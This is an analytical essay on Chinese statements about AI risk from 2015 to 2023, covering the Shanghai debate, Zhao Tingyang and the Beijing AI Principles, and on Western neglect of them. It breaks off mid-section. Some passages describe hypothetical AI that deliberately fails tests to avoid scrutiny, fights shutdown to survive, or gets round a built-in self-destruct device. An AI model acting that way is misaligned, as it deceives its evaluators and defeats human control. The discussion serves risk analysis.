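# Chinese statements of concern about AI risk before 2024, and why Western debate took little notice

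## The assumption about China, and how to read Chinese statements

Between about 2015 and the end of 2023, scientists, research institutes and officials in China made a series of public statements about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The best known are the Beijing AI Principles of 2019, a 2021 paper on the risks of human-level AI, and the Chinese signatures on the open letters of 2023. Officials also wrote repeatedly that AI must stay "controllable". In the United States and Britain, where much of the public argument about AI risk took place, few people cited these statements, and China came up mostly as the rival that would win if the West slowed down.

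That rivalry became a standard argument in the spring of 2023, a few months after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published an open letter (the "pause letter") asking AI companies for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Many people who rejected the idea gave China as their reason.

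### The assumption

In April 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said that a pause in AI development would "simply benefit China", as Prakash (2023) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*. In May the Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, told an audience that "potential adversaries overseas" would not stop if America did. Nextgov's *Pentagon CIO warns against pause in AI development* (2023) named Russia and China. In June the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen closed an essay with a call for Western dominance over China in AI: "We win, they lose" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

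None of these men said in those remarks that the Chinese were indifferent to AI risk. They had to assume only that Chinese developers would carry on, which people can do even when they are frightened. Schmidt himself is an example, since he said in the same interview that things could be worse than people were saying. But the argument is much stronger if nobody in China is worried, because then there is nobody there with whom to agree on a joint slowdown.

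Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, came closest to saying so outright. Their article *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, published in Foreign Affairs on 30 May 2023, opened with the Chernobyl disaster. They defended it that summer in Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*. Kelley said China had a "loose safety culture" in which a technology's promise almost always outweighs its risk. She cited a survey finding that about four in five Chinese were more hopeful than worried about AI, compared with about 35% of Americans. When Webster asked whether anyone in China was warning of the dangers, she said relatively few people were. She also asked whether the Chinese state's support for common standards was "all for show".

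The evidence on how widespread this view was is mostly second-hand, but it comes from several sources. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good and often write about AI risk, a user called DMMF reported that in nearly every conversation about a pause, someone replied that if we don't build it, China will. In June 2023 the magazine Asterisk interviewed Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, for *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*. The interviewer took it as given that some Western commentators thought Chinese researchers had no long-term worries. In Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, looked back on the year and recalled "influential voices" arguing that China did not care about AI risks or was unlikely to act on them.

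The people who pushed back in 2023 mostly disputed a different point. Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University, thought the fear of being overtaken was overblown because Chinese AI lagged behind American AI and depended on it, according to a summary of her op-ed by CSET, her research centre there. DMMF's doubts were also largely about chips and China's limited record of invention. One reply in that forum thread defended China's leaders as people who worry about global catastrophe, but it based this on Xi Jinping's slogan of a common destiny and on Chinese science-fiction films, and cited no Chinese text about AI risk.

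People were still making this assumption two years later. On 25 June 2025 the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing entitled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Representative Dusty Johnson asked whether too much attention to safety could cost America speed. "Absolutely," said Thomas Mahnken, head of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank. He worried more that Americans would tie themselves in knots over everything that might go wrong. He suspected, without giving evidence, that there was "no parallel conversation going on in the PRC about all the risks" (U.S. Congress, 2025). Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* went a little further and said, without attributing the thought to anyone, that China likely had no such fears.

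Nine days before the hearing, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), another Washington think tank, had published a study of that conversation. Its researchers found that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI, and that in February 2025 it had launched a body that it presented as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. So by 2025 Mahnken's suspicion was wrong. It is harder to say whether it was wrong in 2019 or in April 2023, because the answer depends a good deal on what counts as "the risks".

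### The vocabulary of risk

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that humans can. Chinese writers usually call AI at or above human level "strong AI" (*qiang rengong zhineng*), which translators often translate as "AGI". Superintelligence is AI that surpasses humans in all or nearly all intellectual abilities.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of mass death or worse. An existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a catastrophe, but humanity could still recover from it. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system, which could lead to harm on any scale. AI could also cause a catastrophe without loss of control, for example if someone used an obedient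 system to design a weapon.

These distinctions matter for both the Western claim and the Chinese statements. When Webster asked about the dangers, Drexel listed new capabilities for weapons and surveillance, technical failures such as a weapon mistaking a school for a bunker, and over-reliance on AI inside complex systems. None of these requires AGI. Chinese developers could have been careless about such accidents even if leading Chinese scientists feared superintelligence.

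Chinese statements are also hard to interpret because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and a speaker need not specify which. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, writes "safety/security" where the context is ambiguous. *Anquan* can refer to an AI system that escapes its makers, to protecting a model against hackers, or to keeping politically sensitive content off the internet. China's first two regulations aimed at AI, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations. Sheehan explains that these were meant to stop content that was politically sensitive or infringed on the rights of Chinese citizens, but an English reader who sees "safety evaluation" will think of dangerous capabilities.

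Readers can also make the opposite mistake. The 2021 paper on human-level AI is about what English-speaking researchers call AI safety, but its English title, "Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence", makes it sound like a paper on cybersecurity.

Only context settles such cases, and Sheehan shows how. In July 2024 the party leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, without explaining the term. He looked at where the sentence stood. It came after food and drug safety and biosecurity, in a passage on disasters and public safety, while a separate section dealt with online content. He concluded that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though he could not tell which. (*Kekong*, "controllable", has a double meaning of its own: control over a machine, or national control over a technology.)

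### Who speaks, and with what authority

Chinese statements about AI come from people of very different rank. Ng, in *AI Policy in China* (2024), arranges Chinese AI policy in layers, from binding regulation down to voluntary measures. If one adds the party above and the scholars below, the order is roughly this:

| Speaker | Usual form | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Party leaders | Speeches, Central Committee decisions, initiatives in Xi's name | Direction for every ministry, often in very general words |
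| National legislature | Laws | Binding |
| Ministries and regulators | Regulations | Binding on companies |
| Expert committees of ministries | Principles and ethical norms | Soft law: authority without a legal penalty |
| Standards bodies, such as the cybersecurity committee TC260 | Technical standards and guidance | Mostly voluntary, unless a regulator relies on them |
| State-backed institutes, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Principles, research, conferences | None in law |
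| Individual academics | Papers, talks, open letters | None in law |

Anyone who wants proof that "China" worried about losing control of AI will seldom find a text that is both authoritative and explicit. When the legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, it added an article on AI under which the state will improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring and safety/security oversight, as the newsletter *AI Safety in China #23* reported. A national law is about as authoritative as a Chinese text can be, but this one doesn't specify which risks the state will monitor. The 2021 paper on AGI is explicit about the danger it describes, but it isn't binding on anyone.

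The bottom rows of the table deserve more attention than an American reader might give them. Company executives dominate the debate on AI policy in the United States; Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also testified at Mahnken's hearing. Sheehan argues that Chinese executives are less eager and less able to shape public debate. Academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies instead, and officials consult them when developing policy. Sheehan's earlier study, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), describes rule-making as a "policy funnel" in which think tanks, academics and government advisers have their own place.

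The careers of individual scientists support his claim, at least about access. Gao Wen, a co-author of the 2021 paper, directs a major AI laboratory and sits on several high-level advisory bodies. He has also led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the small group at the top of the party, which no other scientist had done when Sheehan wrote in August 2024. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University holds the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and his former students have founded leading Chinese AI companies. Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy, chairs the expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology, so he belongs in two rows of the table.

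However, scientists with access to the leadership did not necessarily influence it. Drexel knew of some Chinese writing on AI safety from before ChatGPT, through a roundup by Ding, and thought it "somewhat peripheral", but he could not tell what effect the writers had. Sheehan is more confident about the scientists' standing, but he too found it unclear, as of 2021, whether their worries about AGI were reaching the government. A paper by Gao Wen is good evidence that a man with access to the leadership took the danger seriously, but it is not evidence of what the leadership thought.

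### What censorship hides

Chinese experts' public statements can be informative even though the experts do not speak freely, but some Western readers dismiss them as worthless. The newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* cites Mahnken's remark as an example of the belief that China has no such debate. It explains that experts generally keep quiet about opinions that conflict with party guidelines, and that a prominent person may repeat a message on instruction. But scholars have considerable room to say what they think about their own field where the leadership has not yet settled on a view.

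If that is right, the date of a statement affects how to read it. Before ChatGPT, the party had no clear public position on AGI, so a professor who warned about it was probably giving a personal opinion. In October 2023 Xi launched an initiative that called for AI to remain under human control. After that, the same warning from the same professor is weaker evidence of the professor's own opinion, since it matches the position of the head of the party.

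Kelley was more pessimistic. She pointed out that the authorities had harassed or detained doctors and journalists who raised the alarm over COVID in Wuhan, and cited similar cases during the SARS and HIV scandals. The comparison seems loose, because the doctors were reporting a disaster that officials wanted to hide, while a scientist who writes about AI that nobody has built yet accuses no one. Ding thought academics might be somewhat protected, and mentioned a Tsinghua professor who had criticised facial recognition in the Beijing metro. Kelley's comparison would fit an engineer who exposed reckless practice at a particular Chinese laboratory. One should expect silence in that situation whether or not the practice was reckless, so silence would not show that the laboratory was careful.

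Most of the statements the essay collects are in Chinese, and many come from speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. The essay argues that this makes it unlikely that the whole conversation is a show for foreigners. It concedes that some scientists may take up the subject to be seen among the world's far-sighted technologists, which is more likely the later they came to it and the less they have to say.

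### Five questions for each statement

A Beijing professor's lecture and a signature at a British summit are different kinds of evidence. Five questions make them easier to compare.

1. **Which risk does the text name?** "AI ethics" can mean anything from biased software to extinction. Ding and a co-author reviewed 26 large Chinese language models and found that about half of the accompanying papers had a section on ethics, governance or safety. Most of it concerned bias, fairness and toxic content.
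2. **Who speaks?** This covers the speaker's rank, and also the capacity in which he or she speaks. A committee chair who signs an open letter does not commit the committee.
3. **To whom?** A government that fears exclusion from international rule-making has a reason to sign a declaration abroad whatever its officials believe, as Sheehan points out about China's part in the British AI summit of 2023. A talk to Chinese students has no such use.
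4. **When could one read it in English?** Drexel remarked that most of the examples in Ding's roundup were not available in English. Nobody can fairly blame an American commentator for missing, in April 2023, a text that no one translated until later.
5. **Who outside China reacted?** Some readers never came across a statement, and others read it and discounted it. Drexel and Kelley belong to the second group: by August 2023 they knew about the Chinese signatures on the open letters, and doubted that they meant much.

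## What Chinese scientists and philosophers said about strong AI, 2015–2022

On 7 January 2015, eight years before the pause letter, Huang Tiejun of Peking University wrote in a Chinese literary weekly that he thought humans could build a "super brain". Over the next seven years, computer scientists, a brain researcher, a historian and a well-known philosopher argued in Chinese about whether machines would overtake people and what would happen if they did. They spoke for themselves and often disagreed, and the party had not yet taken a clear position on AGI.

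### Huang Tiejun's "super brain"

Huang, who later became president of BAAI, saw no fundamental barrier to a machine that matches or surpasses the human brain. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* summarises his reasoning that engineers could approximate the brain in hardware or simulate it in software. He also had reasons to expect the machine to surpass the brain: electronic parts can outperform biological ones, and machines can run indefinitely without rest and work together in any number. A machine could also improve its own design, and the improved version could do the same. Huang thought people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass humans, and he expected AGI itself around 2045.

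He mostly looked forward to it. He hoped that a super brain would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people, and that humans might escape the limits of their bodies by merging into its "even more magnificent" evolution. But he conceded that he might be too optimistic, and that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". He ended with a Classical Chinese version of Alan Turing's line that we can see only a short distance ahead, but can see plenty there to do.

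Huang's list of advantages does not support the hope that a super brain would be broad-minded. Speed, endurance and self-improvement would make a machine more useful if it were kind, but also more dangerous if it were hostile. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence*, published the year before, that great intelligence can go with almost any goal. If so, a super brain need not be broad-minded. Huang could reply that a copy of the human brain would inherit human sympathies, but it might also inherit human narrow-mindedness.

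His forecast has held up better than his view of how it would be achieved. Large language models, which have since come closest to what he described, learned from huge amounts of text, and their designers did not copy the brain's anatomy. He signed the pause letter in 2023, but he had evidently been thinking about self-improving machines since before most people had heard of OpenAI, and in 2015 he wrote about them mainly as something promising.

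### The case that there was nothing to fear

That same January the American blogger Tim Urban published a long post on superintelligence. By February a Chinese translation was spreading on WeChat, China's main messaging app, and alarming many people. William Wang (Wang Weilian), then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, decided to answer it. In *奇点理论* ("Singularity Theory"), published in the *Communications of the China Computer Federation*, Wang (2015) asked whether the theory was science or junk.

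The "singularity" is the supposed moment when machines become more intelligent than people and human history takes an unpredictable turn. Wang traced the idea to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that the technology for superhuman intelligence would exist within 30 years, and to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who put the date at 2045. Wang argued that it did not meet the US National Academy of Sciences' definition of a scientific theory, because it had no mathematical statement or proof, could not be measured, and had no experimental support. He added that it had produced no useful technique in the ten years since Kurzweil's book.

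Much of the article is about Kurzweil himself. Wang searched the paper archive of the main international AI association and found no papers by him. Wang also noted that Kurzweil took 250 pills a day to live until the singularity and sold longevity supplements to his followers.

Wang wrote that people had "no need at all to worry" about their safety. He said that speech recognition failed on children, old people and strong accents, and that translation from Chinese into English was mediocre, which he illustrated with a photograph of a sign whose English text read, in effect, "translation server error". He added that deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) had improved speech and image recognition but had brought no breakthrough in reasoning, logic or planning. He closed with a joke that nobody need fear the robots because their batteries will be flat in twenty minutes,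 and credited it to the computer scientist Justine Cassell.

Wang was right that Kurzweil's dates had no experimental support. Kurzweil's supplement business, however, has no bearing on his claims about computers. The larger weakness in Wang's argument is the step from "machines are clumsy now" to "no need to worry". Everyone he was arguing with already agreed that machines were clumsy in 2015. They disagreed about how long that would last, and Wang had no theory about this either. Within eight years machines could translate Chinese very well. Wang did not think AI researchers should ignore society, though. He pointed to existing work on privacy, law and safety, and to a hundred-year study of AI's effects that Eric Horvitz had started at Stanford.

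The magazine returned to the subject in January 2018 with "Views on Artificial General Intelligence", a two-page article by Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University. Huang replied in the February issue with the two-page "Different Views on Artificial General Intelligence". Both Chinese titles use the term *qiang rengong zhineng*, strong AI. Three years after Wang had dismissed the singularity as junk science, two senior professors thought strong AI worth debating in front of their profession. Huang and his co-authors cited both articles in their 2021 paper on AGI risk.

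### The tiger and the race

The most direct clash took place in Shanghai on 8 July 2017, before more than 300 people. The newspaper Wenhui Bao invited Wei Hui, a computer scientist at Fudan University, to lecture and then debate three other academics. Wenhui Bao's *人工智能* (2017) ("Artificial Intelligence") covers the debate at length.

Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, took the pessimistic view. He said that mass unemployment would make society irreversibly unstable and that AI might eventually even destroy humanity, but he did not explain how the first would lead to the second. He added that science and technology can bring danger and that people should stop some technologies at the source.

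Lin Longnian, a brain researcher at East China Normal University, answered that if China stopped, American and British scientists would speed up, and China would be back where it was a century ago, when it was weak and others beat it. Americans made the same argument about China in 2023. Lin wanted to carry on despite what he had said a moment earlier, when the moderator raised the possibility that AI would wipe out humanity. Lin had put the odds at fifty-fifty, saying that either we destroy the machines or they destroy us. He gave no basis for the figure, and it may have been a quip.

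Jiang, the most worried man on the stage, conceded that if the Chinese did not build AI, others would. He compared the situation to the Manhattan Project, which Einstein had urged on Roosevelt for fear of a German bomb and later saw as an evil that circumstances had forced on him. In a new book, Jiang had classed AI among the technologies that are controversial but that a country now has no choice but to develop. He recommended approaching military AI in the spirit in which China had built its own nuclear weapons. An American official who heard this could have taken it as proof that China would never stop, or as a sign that the two sides had the same fear and might be able to discuss it. Both readings seem fair, since this kind of reasoning holds only while each side expects the other to continue.

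Jiang still challenged Wei, with an answer to people who reason as Wang did. Jiang compared developing AI to raising a tiger, with the people raising it telling themselves that it is still small and a long way from eating anyone. Jiang asked whether it would make more sense to think about the danger before deciding whether to raise the tiger. Wei admitted that as long as the risk is small or people can still control it, researchers think mostly about whether something is technically possible, and that a designer with a new method will want to try it.

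### Whether a dangerous machine must be conscious

Several Chinese writers linked the danger to consciousness. Wei proposed a law for AI, similar to the laws on human cloning, that would let researchers imitate calculation, reasoning and memory but forbid them to imitate consciousness. Lin immediately disagreed, predicting that conscious robots would be a major field and that many countries would invest heavily in it.

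The moderator, the Fudan sociologist Yu Hai, argued that people could stay calm because machines lack consciousness. In an exchange that Wenhui Bao (2017) printed on 19 July, an engineer asked him about the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had told a Beijing audience two days before the debate that inorganic beings would replace organic ones. Yu replied that Harari had contradicted himself, because he accepted that machines have intelligence without consciousness but made a prediction that only made sense if they were conscious. A machine may learn what people like, Yu said, but it cannot understand why they love *Hamlet* or *Dream of the Red Chamber*. He allowed that someone might one day give machines a mind like ours, but he trusted future humans not to let their creation destroy them.

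In *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* (2021), Yuan drew on Marx to reach a similar view. Yuan argued that AI is essentially different from human beings, so its benefits and risks both come from how people use it, which depends on how a society organises production. This argument explains a good deal about unemployment and surveillance, but it would not help much with a system that its makers could no longer stop, which would be as dangerous in a socialist economy as in a capitalist one.

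A machine can do harm without feeling anything. If a program pursues a goal and can work out that people might switch it off, it has a reason to prevent that. Jiang made a similar point in Shanghai when he said that AI with bad intentions might deliberately fail the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, to avoid putting people on their guard. Researchers who test AI models today worry that the models might do much the same thing.

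Fang Binxing, who directs a national laboratory for network security at Guangzhou University, said in 2020 that if AI systems evolve to the point where they need to defend their "right to survive", and will harm people to protect themselves, they will become autonomous systems that can fight humanity, and the result will be disaster. This is a warning about loss of control from a specialist in *anquan* in the sense of network security. It is conditional, and Fang gives no odds or date. The translation appears in Wasil and Durgin's *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). They deliberately looked for statements that acknowledge extreme risks and did not try to describe the debate over how likely those risks are, so their collection will include Fang and leave out Wang. They attribute worries about existential risk to an influential minority of Chinese scholars,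 which seems about right for these years.

### Zhao Tingyang's three conditions

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, went further than any of them in asking what it would take for humans to live safely alongside superintelligence. In 2018, Ding devoted all of *ChinAI Newsletter #14* to Zhao's long essay, under the heading "The Bostrom of China?"

Zhao begins with four near-term worries. One is a paradox about self-driving cars, which he distinguishes from the trolley problem (whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person and spares five). The others are unemployment (he thinks Marx failed to foresee high technology), the way machines may estrange people from one another, and AI weapons. In the long term, Zhao considers superintelligence an existential risk, and he proposes three baseline conditions for safety.

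The world needs **boundless energy**, for example from extremely efficient solar power, so that humans and a superintelligence do not have to compete for resources. This would remove one motive for conflict, but it is hard to achieve if the machines' demand keeps growing. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries roughly nine thousand times the energy that people use today. Machines that started at today's level of use and doubled it about thirteen times would need all of that sunlight, including the light that falls on crops. They would also need metals, land and somewhere to put the waste heat. Boundless energy would not prevent the conflict Fang describes, where machines fight because people might switch them off.

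One proposal is that engineers build in a self-destruct device, a kind of bomb that destroys an AI system if it tries to modify its own programming. The aim is sensible, since a machine that can rewrite itself could delete whatever limits its makers gave it. But a system that learns is always changing in some way, so the designers would have to define which changes set off the bomb, without destroying a useful machine for learning or missing the change that matters. A superintelligence could also write a second program that has no bomb, or persuade a person to remove the device. The most serious problem is that the device does nothing if the original programming was wrong, because a machine can pursue a badly chosen goal without modifying itself.

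**A new world political order.** Zhao calls this order *tianxia*, "all under heaven", an idea he developed from ancient Chinese thought long before he wrote about AI. He argues that politics should start from the world as a whole, so that no country stands outside it as an enemy. Of the three conditions, this one addresses the problem Jiang could not solve in Shanghai. As long as states compete, each has a reason to leave out the bomb, because a rival's machine may be faster without one.

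A *tianxia* order would have to exist before anyone built a superintelligence, and no country has shown much interest in giving up its rivalries to create such an order. An authority strong enough to enforce the rule everywhere would also control the most powerful machines on Earth, and someone would have to restrain it. Zhao probably asked for more than the problem requires. Rivals have agreed to inspect each other's nuclear weapons without becoming friends, and an agreement on a few dangerous kinds of AI might work the same way. Zhao's three conditions fail as a safety plan, but his essay holds up well as a diagnosis because he saw that a technical safeguard does little good if competitors have reason to do without it.

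### Zhang Bo and the control already lost

Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua University in 1978, was less interested in the distant future. At the internet conference in Wuzhen in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, he said people had expected to lose control of robots only when machine intelligence approached or passed human intelligence. But, he said, "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary."

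Zhang meant something more modest than a warning of catastrophe. Nobody can fully explain or predict what a neural network will do, and small disturbances can make it fail, but people can still switch it off, so they have not fully lost control. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he called such problems "an immediate worry rather than a long-term concern", gave deepfake fraud as a present danger, and at that time dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to make weapons. He distinguished deliberate misuse, which requires law and public pressure, from accidents, which require strict testing, supervision from research through to use, and remedies prepared in advance.

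Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger. But he had made the technical complaint for years. His proposal for a "third generation" of AI would combine the explicit knowledge of early expert systems with the data-driven learning of neural networks, to make machines more robust and easier to explain and control. He did not think control could ever be complete, because machines, he has said, need some freedom and initiative to become intelligent and cannot obey in everything. If he is right, engineers cannot solve the problem just by making machines more obedient, and Wang's unimpressive systems of 2015 were no reason to relax.

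### What an English reader could have found

Zhao's essay was available in English the year it came out. Ding, then a graduate student at Oxford, worked for the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, so the translation appeared at the centre of Western thinking about superintelligence. Ding had never heard of Zhao until a friend sent him the essay. In the issue that carried the translation, he attacked "this fiction that there are no discussions of AI ethics happening in China", five years before the arguments over the pause letter.

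The computer scientist Tan Tieniu gave a lecture on AI and its social impact to the standing committee of China's legislature, and it appeared in English almost as quickly. The full text, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018), was published on 29 November, after part of it had run in Ding's newsletter. English readers in 2018 could therefore follow both a philosopher's fears about superintelligence and what a scientist was telling lawmakers.

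The rest was harder to find. Wang, Huang and Zhou wrote in Chinese for Chinese readers, and the Shanghai debate ran in a local newspaper. Wasil and Durgin printed Fang's warning in English four years after he made it. They also included Zhang's 2022 remark that governing AI needs lawyers and ethicists from all over the world as well as engineers. The newsletter essay describing Huang's article and Zhang's speech at Wuzhen appeared in 2026.

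Western warnings reached China much faster than Chinese warnings reached the West. Urban's blog post reached Chinese readers in about a month. The Cambridge physicist Stephen Hawking (2017), in *让人工智能造福人类及其赖以生存的家园* ("Let AI Benefit Humanity and Its Home"), told a Beijing technology conference by video that powerful AI would be "either the best thing, or the worst, ever to happen to humanity", and took questions from Chinese scientists and investors. Harari spoke in Beijing that July.

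## The Beijing AI Principles of 2019

On 25 May 2019 a group of Chinese institutions released the Beijing AI Principles. The last of the fifteen principles calls for continuing research into the risks of AGI and superintelligence. Unlike most earlier Chinese writers on the subject, the institutions supplied an English text themselves, so anyone abroad who worried about superintelligence could have read it within about a week.

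### Who stood behind them

Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the drafting of the principles, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) led their release. The official English version, *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, comes with a list of bodies that endorsed the text on the day of release, including Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institutes of automation and computing technology, and an industry alliance.

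Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, three of China's largest technology companies, were linked to the principles through the alliance, but reports gave them a larger role as the news spread. Xinhua, the state news agency, described "an AI industrial league involving firms like Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent" in *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019). TechNode, an English-language site on Chinese technology, listed the three companies themselves as endorsers. Hannover Messe, a German trade fair, reported on its website in *China develops ethical guidelines for AI use* that they had helped to draft the code. The official list names only the alliance, though it ends in "etc.", and the companies may well have had a say in the drafting. But a trade association's endorsement of a text does not commit its members to anything.

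The degree of state support for the text must also be inferred. The Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government backed BAAI. TechNode thought the ministry had "very likely" approved the text, but noted that it was not a central government document and did not carry the leadership's full authority. The text belongs with the state-backed institutes, near the bottom of the ranking given earlier.

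Chinese companies and professional bodies had already been seeking rules for AI. In January 2019 the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence set up a committee to draft ethical guidelines, and in March Baidu and Tencent called on the government to regulate new technologies, the South China Morning Post reported. Neither company had published principles of its own. TechNode called the Beijing text the first declaration of AI principles from China's public sector.

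China Daily's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019), published on 28 May, dates the release to the 25th, and Xinhua reported it on the evening of the 26th. TechNode and several others give the 28th, perhaps because the text went online that day. Some web pages also confuse these fifteen principles with the eight Governance Principles that an expert committee of the science ministry issued in June. Confusing the two means attributing an institute's warning about superintelligence to a government committee. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, from MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, described the June text as the most official formulation of Chinese AI ethics up to 2021.

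### The fifteen principles

The Beijing AI Principles fall into three groups. Seven concern research and development. Under these, AI should do good for society and the environment and serve humanity, which includes respecting privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights. Developers should consider the ethical, legal and social effects of their products and act to reduce the risks. They should make systems more reliable, to control those risks, as well as fairer, more transparent and easier to audit. AI should also benefit people whom developers would otherwise neglect. Developers should set up open platforms so that no company monopolises the data.

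The three principles on use are shorter. Users should know enough to run a system as its designers intended. They should give informed consent and be able to withdraw their data or leave a service when something unexpected happens. People should receive training to help them adapt to AI, emotionally as well as technically.

The first of the five governance principles advises caution about applications that could have a huge effect on employment. The other four call for cooperation across fields and borders, rules that keep pace with the technology, more detailed guidelines for particular uses, and long-term planning.

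Most of this could have appeared in a European or American statement. In *Beijing's AI Principles*, the blogger greentfrapp (2019) compared the Chinese and English versions and found no significant differences apart from some mistranslations. The blogger took the official translation as a sign that the drafters wanted foreign readers. The general language and brief, informal presentation made the blogger suspect that the drafters had not put much effort into the text.

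### Controlling risks

Three of the fifteen principles bear on catastrophic risk. One of them, "Control Risks", calls for continuous efforts to improve the "maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability" of AI systems, to ensure security for data, "safety and security" for the system, and safety for the environment in which it runs. All three phrases probably translate the same Chinese word, *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", so the translator had to choose between them each time.

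This principle could apply to a delivery robot, whose environment is a pavement, or to a superintelligence, whose environment might be the whole planet. Nothing in the wording suggests that the drafters had superintelligence in mind here. The principle also sets no level of controllability that a system must reach before anyone may use it. A laboratory that makes an uncontrollable system slightly more controllable has made an effort to improve it, and so has complied.

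The Beijing AI Principles do not provide for a failure of control. Their only fallback is that users should be able to revoke their data and leave the service. This protects customers against a bad app, but it would not help much against the machine Fang Binxing described, which fights people who threaten its survival, because such a machine does not need customers' consent to keep running.

### The "malicious AI race"

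The second relevant principle, "Harmony and Cooperation", calls for a global system of AI governance, partly to "avoid malicious AI race". The Chinese word translated as "race" is probably *jingzheng*, which also covers ordinary business competition. But Zeng, the lead drafter, told Xinhua that he hoped for cooperation between countries as well as between organisations, so he, at least, was thinking about more than competition among Chinese companies.

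"Malicious" is an odd word here, because a race of this kind needs only mutual suspicion. Lin and Jiang bore no malice when they argued in Shanghai that China could not risk stopping. If the drafters meant to exclude only malicious racing, every government can justify continuing to race, since each will think the malice is on the other side. Perhaps they meant "vicious", as in "vicious circle", and the English is one of the mistranslations.

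The principle ends with a phrase that few foreign readers can have understood, the philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis". Danit Gal, who advised a United Nations panel on digital cooperation, reported Zeng's explanation of it in an essay for the British foundation Nesta. Zeng said the phrase comes from the Chinese idea of harmony, in which forms of life evolve together rather than compete, and he applied it especially to humans and machines. This hope is attractive but doesn't help two laboratories that distrust each other. The Beijing AI Principles named no forum where rivals might meet and no way for one to check what the other was building.

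### The clause on superintelligence

"Long-term Planning" is two sentences long. The first encourages continuous research on the potential risks of "Augmented Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Superintelligence". The second calls for considering "strategic designs" to ensure that AI will always benefit society and nature.

By 2019 very few institutions of this standing anywhere had used the word "superintelligence" in a statement of principles. The Beijing AI Principles also give the subject some prominence by mentioning long-term planning in the preamble, next to research, use and governance. But the sentence that mentions superintelligence is vague about the risks, which could be extinction, mass unemployment, or the estrangement between people that worried Zhao. The sentence also lists "augmented intelligence", which usually means technology that strengthens human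 thinking, so the list is not only about machines that escape human control.

The verbs are also weak. The drafters want research to be encouraged and designs to be considered, but they don't say who should do either, and they offer no money. They describe no warning sign at which developers should slow down or call in the government. The clause carries no penalty, and a company could ignore it for ten years without breaking it. Yet its goal of ensuring that AI will *always* be beneficial is about as hard as any set in this field, and the drafters expect research and "strategic designs" to achieve it.

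It is also in tension with the principle on "Adaptation and Moderation", under which governance should match the current state of AI to avoid hindering proper uses. This is sensible for most technologies, because regulators who act too early tend to regulate the wrong thing. But rules for superintelligence may be needed before it exists. A regulator who fits the rules to today's AI, Jiang's tiger cub, has in effect decided to let it grow up. One can reconcile the two principles by doing the research now and making the rules later, which was probably the intention, but this works only if somebody recognises when the rules are needed.

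Zeng seems to have meant the clause seriously. He returned to the subject in the open letters of 2023, and in February 2026 he was still arguing that safety should come first, in an interview China Daily published as *Superintelligence development* (2026). It is unclear what the universities that endorsed the document thought of the clause, and they may not have considered it closely, since it came at the end of the last of fifteen principles.

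### Asilomar, the OECD and the European Union

The most likely model for the clause is the American *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). A conference at Asilomar, California, produced the 23 principles that year, and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the later pause letter, published them. The last five deal with "longer-term issues" and are much blunter than anything in the Beijing text. They state that people should plan for "catastrophic or existential risks" and reduce them in proportion to their expected impact, that self-improving or self-copying systems need strict safety and control measures, and that superintelligence should serve all humanity "rather than one state or organization".

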